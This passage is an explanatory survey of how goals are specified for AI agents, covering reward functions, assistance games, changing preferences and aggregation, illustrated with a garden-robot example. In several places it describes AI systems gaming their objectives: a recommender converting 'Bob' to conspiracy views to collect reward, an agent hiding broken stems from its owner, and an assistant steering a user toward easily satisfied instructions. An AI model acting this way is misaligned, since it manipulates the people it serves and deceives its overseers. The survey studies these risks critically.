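The theorem shows only that a suitable reward function exists, not that anybody knows it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but somebody has to be able to supply the preferences that the algorithm takes as input. The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined also assumes that the human has a single reward function. The reward hypothesis therefore supports both sides equally. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that inverse reinforcement learning may give inadequate results if it fits a plain sum of rewards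 to someone whose preferences are not additive.

### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

Bowling and colleagues first consider subjective goals, where the agent pursuing the goal is also the one that has it. This agent must be able to compute the reward from its own observations and actions. They separately consider objective goals, where a designer has the goal and a different agent pursues it. The designer has her own stream of observations, which may include things the agent cannot see, and the five axioms apply to her preferences over what she observes. She computes each reward, discounts it and sends it to the agent, which only has to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives.

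Suppose the garden's owner can see broken stems from an upstairs window but the robot's camera cannot detect them. If the goal is the robot's own, its reward can depend on whether the robot crossed the bed but not on whether a stem broke. The reward can depend on broken stems if the goal is the owner's, and the theorem still holds. Bowling and colleagues include cases where the designer expresses her preferences through demonstrations, rankings or conversation with the system.

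This version is close to Russell's starting point, since a person has the goal and the machine does not. The robot relies on its owner to keep sending numbers. When she goes out, it is like an agent in a monitored MDP whose supervisor has left.

### Putting the unknown reward into the state

One can also defend the standard formulation by arguing that an unknown reward needs no new theory. Suppose the true reward function is one of a family R_θ(s, a), where θ is unknown to the agent and never changes. The designer can define a larger state (s, θ), which contains both the situation and the true value of θ, with these transitions and rewards:

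P₊((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise

R₊((s, θ), a) = R_θ(s, a)

The designer can write down R₊ completely. The agent is uncertain only about which state it is in, like the agent in the four-cell corridor. It keeps a belief b(θ) and can calculate any action's expected reward, Σ b(θ) R_θ(s, a), without ever receiving a reward. This idea underlies the reduction that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved for their two-player game.

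In the garden, let the cost of crossing, c, be either 0 or 10, with probability 0.5 each. Its expected value is 5, so the robot takes the long route, which has an expected return of −6, compared with −7 for the short route. All the theory of POMDPs applies, and the difference between a known and an unknown reward seems to lie in what the designer puts in the state.

The construction is correct, but a POMDP also needs an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. For a robot in a corridor, engineers can measure this by putting the robot in each cell and recording what its sensors detect. Here the observations are the owner's actions, and the designer needs the probability of each action for each value of θ. The designer can't measure these probabilities in the same way, because nobody can set the owner's cost to 10, record her behaviour, then set it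 to 0 and record it again.

Suppose the designer assumes that when the robot approaches the bed, an owner with c = 10 shouts with probability 0.8 and an owner with c = 0 shouts with probability 0.1. If the robot approaches and hears nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(c = 10 | silence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

The expected penalty for crossing falls to about 1.8, which raises the short route's expected return to −3.8, so the robot crosses. But if the owner was out, her silence was not evidence. The robot updated its belief correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, because the designer's model left out the possibility that she was not there.

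The family of reward functions can also be wrong. If the owner cares about a hedgehog under the bed but no R_θ depends on the hedgehog, the robot can't learn the right reward from any amount of evidence. Putting θ into the hidden state gives the problem an exact mathematical form, but the designer still has to supply the possible rewards, the prior and a model of the person.

### The reward as a design tool

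Supporters of treating the reward as given can also argue that it need not represent what the designer wants. Barto describes experiments with Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis that automated the search for a reward signal, an approach Sutton and Barto's textbook also reports. Simulated agents learned in several environments, and a fitness function separate from the reward scored their behaviour.

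Barto relates this to a question that the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked about evolution: if only successful descendants count, why do people want anything else? His answer is that rewards work best when they encourage behaviour that is useful across many environments. If food tends to be in places with certain features, and those features stay the same over many generations, a reward for approaching them can help an animal. A reward for going to one location would help only if the food stayed there, so the animal has to learn the location within its own lifetime. In the simulations, rewarding exploration or play as well as eating could lead to higher fitness than rewarding only behaviour directly tied to survival.

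Choosing the training signal this way still requires a correct objective, because the search depends on the designer's fitness function. If that function does not count broken flowers, the program will look for a reward that produces fast robots, and the best one may well lead them to cross the flower bed.

### "Reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis concerns whether a reward can express any goal. Silver and colleagues go further, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They hypothesise that pursuing even one simple goal in a rich enough environment would produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise and handle nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them.

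They also suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised pain would still have to see, move and handle objects. The reward can also include people's ratings or survey answers, which lets a designer pursue "I'll know it when I see it" goals. In the AIhub interview, Sutton says reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. The agent still needs to learn a model of the world.

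Silver and colleagues present this as a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. Their examples include board games, Atari games and robots that learn to grip objects, and they acknowledge that these are far narrower than the natural world. A simple check can measure success in all of them, so they provide little evidence about tasks where people disagree about the right reward.

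If many rewards lead to similar abilities, an agent's competence is weak evidence that its reward was the right one. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and learns to encourage young children to make less mess. A robot that frightened the children out of the kitchen might earn just as much reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to their article, argues that even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, building it this way would greatly increase the likelihood of harm. It favours agents that can consider several conflicting objectives.

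### Rewards that users can correct

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) addresses tasks whose rewards seem ill-defined. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded in simulators with precise rewards but not on open-ended problems in the real world. Language models became much more general by learning from human text and human judgements. Silver and Sutton think this also limits them, because an expert who judges a cake recipe without anybody baking it may reject a recipe that would have worked. They prefer "grounded" rewards that measure consequences, such as whether the person who ate the cake enjoyed it, a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results.

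Somebody still has to choose which consequences count towards the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises the current reward at the lower level of optimisation, and at the upper level the system uses the user's reports of how satisfied they are to adjust the network and increase that satisfaction.

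In the garden, the system might start with a reward of −1 per step and no penalty for crossing the tulip bed. The robot crosses the bed, the owner complains, and the system raises the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds 4, the robot goes around. Nobody had to know the right penalty in advance, but the robot destroyed some tulips before the penalty was high enough.

Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. The system could change the machine's reward when people show concern, before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also expect the time needed for real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow AI self-improvement.

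Like Russell's, this proposal does not assume that the designer knows the right reward function at the start, but it treats feedback differently. Silver and Sutton note that one can view the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the adjustable reward function as a means of maximising it. The user's report then works like the button marked "bad" when an engineer wires it to the reward input, so an agent that hid the broken stems would lose no reward.

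Russell and Norvig's objection to correcting objectives by trial and error applies here too. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing learning from experience. It trains agents by reinforcement learning without pre-training or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. People would still have to choose the environments and decide what counts as success in them.

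## The case for treating the reward as unknown to the machine

After the owner complains, Silver and Sutton's system raises the penalty for crossing the tulips. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes a machine that is unsure about the reward from the start, so it has a reason to find out about the tulips before it steps on them. He and his colleagues turned this proposal into a mathematical model, the assistance game, which predicts how such a machine would behave.

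### Russell's argument

Russell starts from the usual definition of intelligence, which is that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, but a machine has no objectives of its own, so its designers supply one. Control theory, economics and statistics similarly use a cost to minimise or a utility to maximise. Russell objects that nothing in this definition makes the machine's objective match those of the people it serves.

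The machine's reward would match people's objectives if designers could write those objectives down correctly. Russell and Norvig argue in their textbook that this is much harder outside tasks such as chess. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell gives the example of recommending a medical treatment. The right choice depends on the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors, the insurers and the taxpayers, and nobody knows all of these when a new case arrives. By preferences he means a ranking of lotteries over complete futures, so a full specification would have to cover every trade-off the machine might face.

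A wrong objective also does more damage in a more capable machine, which is better at finding ways to achieve it. Russell's example is the software that selects content on social media, typically to maximise the probability that users click. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing what they like, because people with more extreme views are more predictable. Russell blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, but his argument requires only that the software can influence its users and that its objective gives it no reason not to.

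Russell concludes that machines should pursue our objectives, which are in us and not in them. He sets out three principles for building such machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Behaviour here includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and the things people have made. For example, a neatly bordered flowerbed that nobody has walked on is some evidence that somebody cares about it.

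A machine can follow the first principle without sharing our tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. It should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Its objective stays fixed, and only its estimate of what the person wants changes.

Russell's claim that such machines will inevitably be uncertain about our objectives holds only for machines designed to pursue whatever people want and to reason correctly about the evidence. The garden robot with c = 0 also has no access to its owner's objectives, yet it has no uncertainty about them. Designers therefore have to build in the uncertainty by giving the machine a prior over possible rewards.

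### The standard model as a special case

Russell calls the standard model an "extreme special case" of his own. It applies when designers can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly within the machine's range of possible actions, as with a chess program that can only move pieces. The machine's prior then gives probability 1 to a single reward function, so no human action can change its belief, and it plans as it would in an ordinary MDP.

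Defenders of the standard formulation can make the reverse claim, since adding θ to the hidden state turns the unknown reward into a known one. Both claims are mathematically correct, so the choice between them has to rest on other grounds. Russell favors treating the reward as unknown because the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it is running. If no more evidence could arrive, the machine could average over the possible rewards and treat the average as known.

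### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1960, after seeing Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did, Norbert Wiener warned about the purpose we put into machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on users being able to interfere, so the warning applies to it only where they cannot do so in time.

In 1998 Stuart Russell published a short paper, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments", on inferring a reward function from behaviour, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for doing so. In this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner only observes, and the person it watches does the task as if alone.

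Alan Fern and his colleagues studied a machine that helps a person while learning the person's goal. In their hidden-goal MDP, the person and a computer assistant take turns acting, and the goal is the only part of the state that the assistant cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own model, but Fern's team model the person as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, so the person never has a reason to act merely to inform the assistant.

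### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the robot and the owner are |
| A^H | The human's actions | Shout, point, walk, do nothing |
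| A^R | The robot's actions | Steps in each direction |
| T(s′ given s, a^H, a^R) | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | Where each step leads |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | c = 0 or c = 10 |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward, which both players share | −1 per step, −c for crossing |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior over starting states and θ | Probability 0.5 for each c |
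| γ | The discount factor | 1 |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. At every step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. Only the human sees θ, so only her policy can depend on it. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected return, averaged over the prior.

The human has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, because a better-informed robot collects more of the reward they share. Neither gets a separate reward for teaching or learning. The game differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee with interests of their own, because the robot has no interests apart from the shared reward. The difficulty comes entirely from the robot not knowing the reward function.

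Both players also know the prior, so the human can work out what the robot will infer from each action. This is a demanding assumption. To teach the garden robot this way, its owner would need to know what probability the robot initially assigned to her caring about tulips.

Russell lists other consequences of the model besides the robot's incentive to let people switch it off. Under certain assumptions about the prior, the robot's help never has negative expected value for the human. The robot also generally avoids changing things whose value it doesn't know, so it would tend to leave the flowerbed alone even without evidence that anybody cared about it.

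### Paper clips and staples

A small example in the CIRL paper shows why the human would teach. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paper clip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes 2 clips, 1 of each, or 2 staples. The robot sees this and then makes 90 clips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

Suppose first that the human acts as if she were alone. Making 2 clips is worth 2θ, making one of each is worth 1, and making 2 staples is worth 2(1 − θ). She makes 2 clips if θ is above 0.5 and 2 staples if it is below. Making one of each is never better than both alternatives, and at exactly 0.5 all three options are worth the same.

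A robot that expects this behaviour takes 2 clips as a sign that θ lies between 0.5 and 1. Because it gets no further evidence, it does best to act on the average value, 0.75. At that value 90 clips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 clips. Likewise, if it sees 2 staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

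Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. She is then choosing between three combined totals:

- 2 clips lead to 92 clips, worth 92θ.
- 1 of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51.
- 2 staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). The first condition holds when θ is at most 51/92 (about 0.554), and the second holds when θ is at least 41/92 (about 0.446), so the human makes one of each when θ is between these values.

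At θ = 0.49, for example, making 2 staples is worth 1.02 to her and making one of each is worth 1. She gives up 0.02 by making one of each, which makes sense only as a signal that leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

The robot has no reason to change its responses once it realises what she is doing. It now infers from 2 clips that θ is above 0.554, with an average of 0.777, which makes 90 clips even more attractive than before. One of each still implies an average of 0.5. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls this a pedagogic equilibrium.

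To see how much the signal is worth, we can average the combined total over all values of θ:

| What happens | Average total value |
|---|---|
| The robot ignores the human's choice | 51.50 |
| The human acts as if alone, and the robot learns from her choice | 69.00 |
| The human signals, and the robot learns from her choice | 69.27 |
| The robot knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Most of the gain comes from the robot's observations. The signal adds only 0.27, but that is nearly all of the remaining possible gain.

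### Teaching a robot by demonstration

Teaching matters more when an ordinary demonstration reveals less of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated human started in the middle of the map and steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone.

The reward in each cell depends on its distance from several fixed points. The robot knows where the points are but not their weights, which lie between −1 and 1 and can make a point attractive or unattractive. It estimates the weights with maximum entropy IRL, which Kochenderfer and colleagues also describe in their textbook.

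The experiment compared two ways of demonstrating. The "expert" human collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The "instructive" human instead chooses the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the route, and φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward for the demonstration. The second penalizes totals that would mislead the robot, and η sets the weight of this penalty.

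In the paper's example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The instructive human visits both areas.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both methods on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the routes that the two sets of rewards would produce differ (the KL divergence). Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the figures, and lower is better for all of them:

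| Demonstration | Features | Regret | KL divergence | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| Instructive | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 10 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure. With 10 features, they cut regret by almost three quarters, even though the estimated rewards were nearly as far from the true ones as before. The robot evidently did not need an accurate reward function to act well, as long as the errors did not affect its choices.

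A follow-up experiment varied how closely the robot expected the human's behaviour to follow her preferences. Regret was lowest when the robot expected behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. It learned nothing from watching her if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different weights predicted the same route, so she had no way to show which were correct.

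A program, rather than human participants, produced both kinds of demonstration in these experiments, and it relied on knowing how the robot learned to produce the instructive kind. The results therefore show how much good teaching helps this robot learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach in this way, but they did not test this.

### Assistance and reward learning

The robot in the grid learns first and acts afterwards. Most systems that learn a reward, including those trained by RLHF, have the same two stages. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) calls this two-stage approach reward learning and argues instead for assistance, in which a single policy both learns and acts. That policy can take into account how an action now will affect what it learns later.

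One example is a robot that has to bake a pie. It doesn't know whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and the person is too busy to answer questions for now. The sensible plan is to make the dough, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling later. A robot that must settle on a reward before it acts would have to either wait to start or guess the filling.

Shah and colleagues describe two other behaviours that depend on combining learning with action. First, a robot can ask only the questions that turn out to matter. The garden robot could check whether the path is clear, and ask about the tulips only if something blocks the way around. With a separate learning stage, it would have to ask about tulips, hedges and garden furniture in advance. Second, a robot can learn from what people do for their own purposes. If the owner walks around the bed to fetch her watering can,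 the robot can learn from this and change its route while she is still in the garden.

A designer could get some of these benefits by alternating between the two stages, as Sutton and Barto's designers do when they adjust a reward by trial and error. The robot could make the dough under one estimate of the reward and receive a better estimate before adding the filling. But it would leave the filling until last only by luck, because it would not plan for the possibility of learning more. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the behaviours in small, simple environments, and a single policy that handles both stages is much harder to compute.

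Similar behaviour can emerge from training. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), Woodward and colleagues trained two neural networks together, a "principal" that is given the class of object to collect and an assistant that is not. Both receive +1 for an object of the right class and −1 for any other. When moving carried a penalty, the assistant contributed more of the reward than the principal did. In a second experiment, the assistant could see less, to test whether it would seek information. The pair averaged a reward of 4.7, of which the assistant contributed 1.9. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that the networks developed ways of sharing information, seeking it and answering questions without being rewarded for doing so.

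In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to software assistants. They criticise coding tools that complete what the user is typing, because a good assistant's actions should complement the user's rather than predict or replace them. They propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF.

### Depending on the human

Woodward's networks had trained together, so each had learned the other's signals, but a person and a robot may not have. The office-supplies game has another equilibrium with the code reversed, in which the human makes 2 staples to ask for clips and 2 clips to ask for staples. This works almost as well if both players know the code, with an average total of 68.28. But if θ is 0.9 and the human uses the reversed code while the robot reads her choice in the ordinary way, they end up with 92 staples, worth 9.2. If the robot had known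 the code, they would have had 90 clips and 2 staples, worth 81.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method for computing an optimal pair of policies assumes that somebody can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". Hadfield-Menell later proved that a pedagogic equilibrium need not be the best available, so two players who have adapted to each other perfectly can still communicate in a poor code.

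The basic game also assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In it, a human plays a bandit without knowing which arm gives the most reward, and a robot tries to help while she learns. In simulations, the robot improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested, but it needed the right model of the human. When it assumed that she already knew the best arm and only made occasional mistakes, its help could leave her worse off than no help, because it treated her early experiments as evidence of what she wanted.

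θ can also change over time. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, whose preferences may have changed, and he worries that it might gradually shape those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, lets the preference change from one round to the next. It compares the human and robot with the best joint policies in hindsight, scoring each round by the human's preference at the time. That standard measures how well the robot keeps up with her preferences, but doesn't settle which preference it should serve when earlier and later ones conflict.

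## The case against a single reward function, known or unknown

In Russell's formulation, a true reward function exists, but the machine is uncertain which one it is. Defenders of the standard formulation also assume that one exists, but disagree with Russell about who has to know it. Other researchers doubt that any fixed function that outputs a single number can represent what people want. Some of their objections are mathematical, and others concern how people form and change their preferences and disagree with each other.

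### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer's task is one thing, and the reward she writes to convey it is another. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to state a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as good and others as ones to avoid
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning fixed-length sequences of states and actions

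A reward function expresses the first kind of task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower return. It expresses the other two kinds if the returns match the ordering. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function (one that depends only on the latest step) can express.

A small gardening task has the same structure as one of their examples. A robot plants tulips in the left bed and then the right, choosing red or yellow for each. The owner wants the two beds to differ but doesn't mind which is red. The state records only which bed the robot is at, so there are four possible rewards: r₁ and y₁ for red and yellow on the left, and r₂ and y₂ for the same colors on the right.

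| Left bed | Right bed | Return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | r₁ + y₂ | yes |
| yellow | red | y₁ + r₂ | yes |
| red | red | r₁ + r₂ | no |
| yellow | yellow | y₁ + y₂ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to r₁ + y₁ + r₂ + y₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot choose rewards that give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

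She could settle for one acceptable policy by setting r₁ and y₂ to 1 and the others to 0. The robot then plants red on the left and yellow on the right, which is fine. But if it has no red bulbs when it starts, it plants yellow on the left for no reward and yellow on the right for a reward of 1, so the beds match.

A larger state solves the problem. If the state at the right bed includes the colour of the left one, the designer can give a reward of 1 for planting the other colour. Both acceptable policies then return 1 and the other two return 0. A larger state also works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it never turns. But the number of possible states grows quickly as the agent has to remember more. A full record of 20 beds has about a million possible values. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on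 the whole history, partly because agents would struggle to learn them.

The owner's wish breaks Bowling and colleagues' axiom about time, because the first colour reverses her ranking of the second. Their account also excludes one of the counterexamples in the 2021 paper, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same outcomes, so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes.

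Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's tasks are not random sets of policies, so this does not show how often a real designer would have the problem. She can check for it with an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. She also has to know which environment the robot will work in, because a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that suits both.

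Other ways to state a goal have different limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a combination of several rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the tulip example, one reward could count red beds and another yellow beds, and a policy would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on each. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with linear temporal logic, in which goals are conditions on the order of events. Each formalism can express some orderings of policies that the other cannot.

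These results apply equally to known and unknown rewards. If no Markov reward expresses the owner's wish, none of the candidates R_θ in a robot's prior does either, and the robot will never learn the wish by watching her. The larger state helps both the robot that knows its reward and the one that must learn it, so the main lesson is to choose the state carefully.

### Goals without a common measure

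Enlarging the state does not help when a person has no ranking to express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Similarly, there may be no common scale for comparing the value of a walk on the beach with that of a good breakfast, but a reward function has to put both on one scale.

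*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a weightier example. Someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option better without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, a slight fall in the risk of poverty at home would make her prefer to stay. If she still cannot decide after such a fall, her view cannot be described by giving each option a single number, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

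Making the reward function unknown does not help represent a hard choice, because every candidate R_θ is still a complete ranking. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to stay or leave, and a machine assigns probability 0.5 to a function that scores staying 10 points above leaving and 0.5 to one that scores it 4 points below. On average staying is 3 points ahead, so the machine recommends it, perhaps after asking questions to find out which function is hers. The machine treats the difficulty of her choice as its own uncertainty about her reward function.

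*Three Dogmas* grants that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma. It asks only that researchers know what they give up when they write a reward and stay open to other ways of describing goals. Sutton answers that people do trade off unlike things, and he is right about much of daily life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality. They object to using one for an assistant that helps with everything.

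### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, rather than preferences being basic, and that a ranking leaves the reasons out. The garden's owner may send the robot around the flowerbed because she loves tulips, or because the short route passes a neighbour's bedroom window. She ranks the two routes the same way in either case, but only the second reason still applies in winter, when nothing is growing.

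"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that designers align a machine with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It leaves hard choices to her but helps her make informed ones, and it lets her values develop without manipulating them. It might also refuse a request to harm somebody else.

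They argue that language model training already works somewhat like this. The people who compare outputs for RLHF usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not which answer they would like for themselves, so their judgements are data about a standard.

This proposal changes what the number in a reward model stands for but still requires one, because a developer who trains an assistant to meet a standard needs some signal of how well it does so. Two answers may also both be acceptable when the assistant can give only one. The proposal further depends on an agreement that nobody has reached yet. It can, however, give an assistant a reason to refuse a request or stay neutral that does not depend on an estimate of the user's preferences.

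Maximising a single total reward across all of an assistant's work can also give the assistant an incentive to influence the user's instructions. Suppose the reward is R(s, c), where c is the user's current instruction, and the assistant maximises the sum over a year. Instructions that are easy to satisfy yield more reward, so the assistant benefits from talking the user into giving them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that incomplete preferences, which leave different sequences of instructions unranked, could remove this incentive.

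### Preferences that change and that a machine can change

A person who knows exactly what she wants today may want something else next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a dynamic reward MDP, which has the usual states and actions and a family of reward functions R_θ. The parameter θ describes the person's current state of mind and can change at every step. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, so the machine's actions can affect both.

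In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views when the system stops. Original Bob gives 10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him the material. Converted Bob gives −100 and 100. Over ten steps, starting with original Bob, the totals are:

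| Policy | Scored by original Bob | Scored by converted Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The 800 in the last column is the sum of one step at −100, before Bob changes, and nine at 100. A system that maximises this total will convert him. When three or more steps remain, the later rewards outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, because these systems count each click according to the user's state of mind when clicking.

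Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives for such problems.

| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | Result for original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one he has at that step | Converted | Often rewards influence |
| Final | The one he ends with | Converted | Ignores his earlier objections |
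| Initial | The one he starts with | Left alone | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Cannot help him improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The one he has at that step, if his views develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The present one, for one step only | Left alone | Less capable, and still favours clickbait |
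| Privileged | One that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | The designer has to know which is right |
| Unambiguous improvement | All of them, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

The initial reward fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, though it seems the safest choice for Bob. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that optimizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then values it at −10 per step.

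No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can settle all such cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge; when energised, she gives them −100 and 100. The numbers and transitions are identical to Bob's, so such a formula must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

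The standard assistance game assumes that θ never changes, so the robot will take Bob's new enthusiasm for conspiracy theories as evidence that he liked them all along. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change, but their scoring works like the real-time objective, which is safe only if the robot can't affect how the preference changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection, that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

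### People who disagree

Most machines serve more than one person. The usual argument for adding up their preferences rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the machine's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. If the machine also prefers whatever everybody prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

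U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine the weights. To make them equal, Harsanyi needed a separate argument about choosing without knowing which person you will be. Even equal weights are not enough. Suppose Ana and Ben share the garden, and Ana sets the penalty for crossing the flowerbed at 10 while Ben sets it at 0.

| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −6 | −12 |
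| Ben | −6 | −2 |
| Sum | −12 | −14 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | −18 | −16 |

The robot goes around in the third row and crosses in the fourth. But doubling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences. To add the two scales together, someone has to decide how Ana's points compare with Ben's, and neither person's choices can show that.

A robot with one owner computes the same first sum if it thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 10. That robot can learn the value of c by watching its owner. With Ana and Ben, the robot already knows everything about both, and they still disagree.

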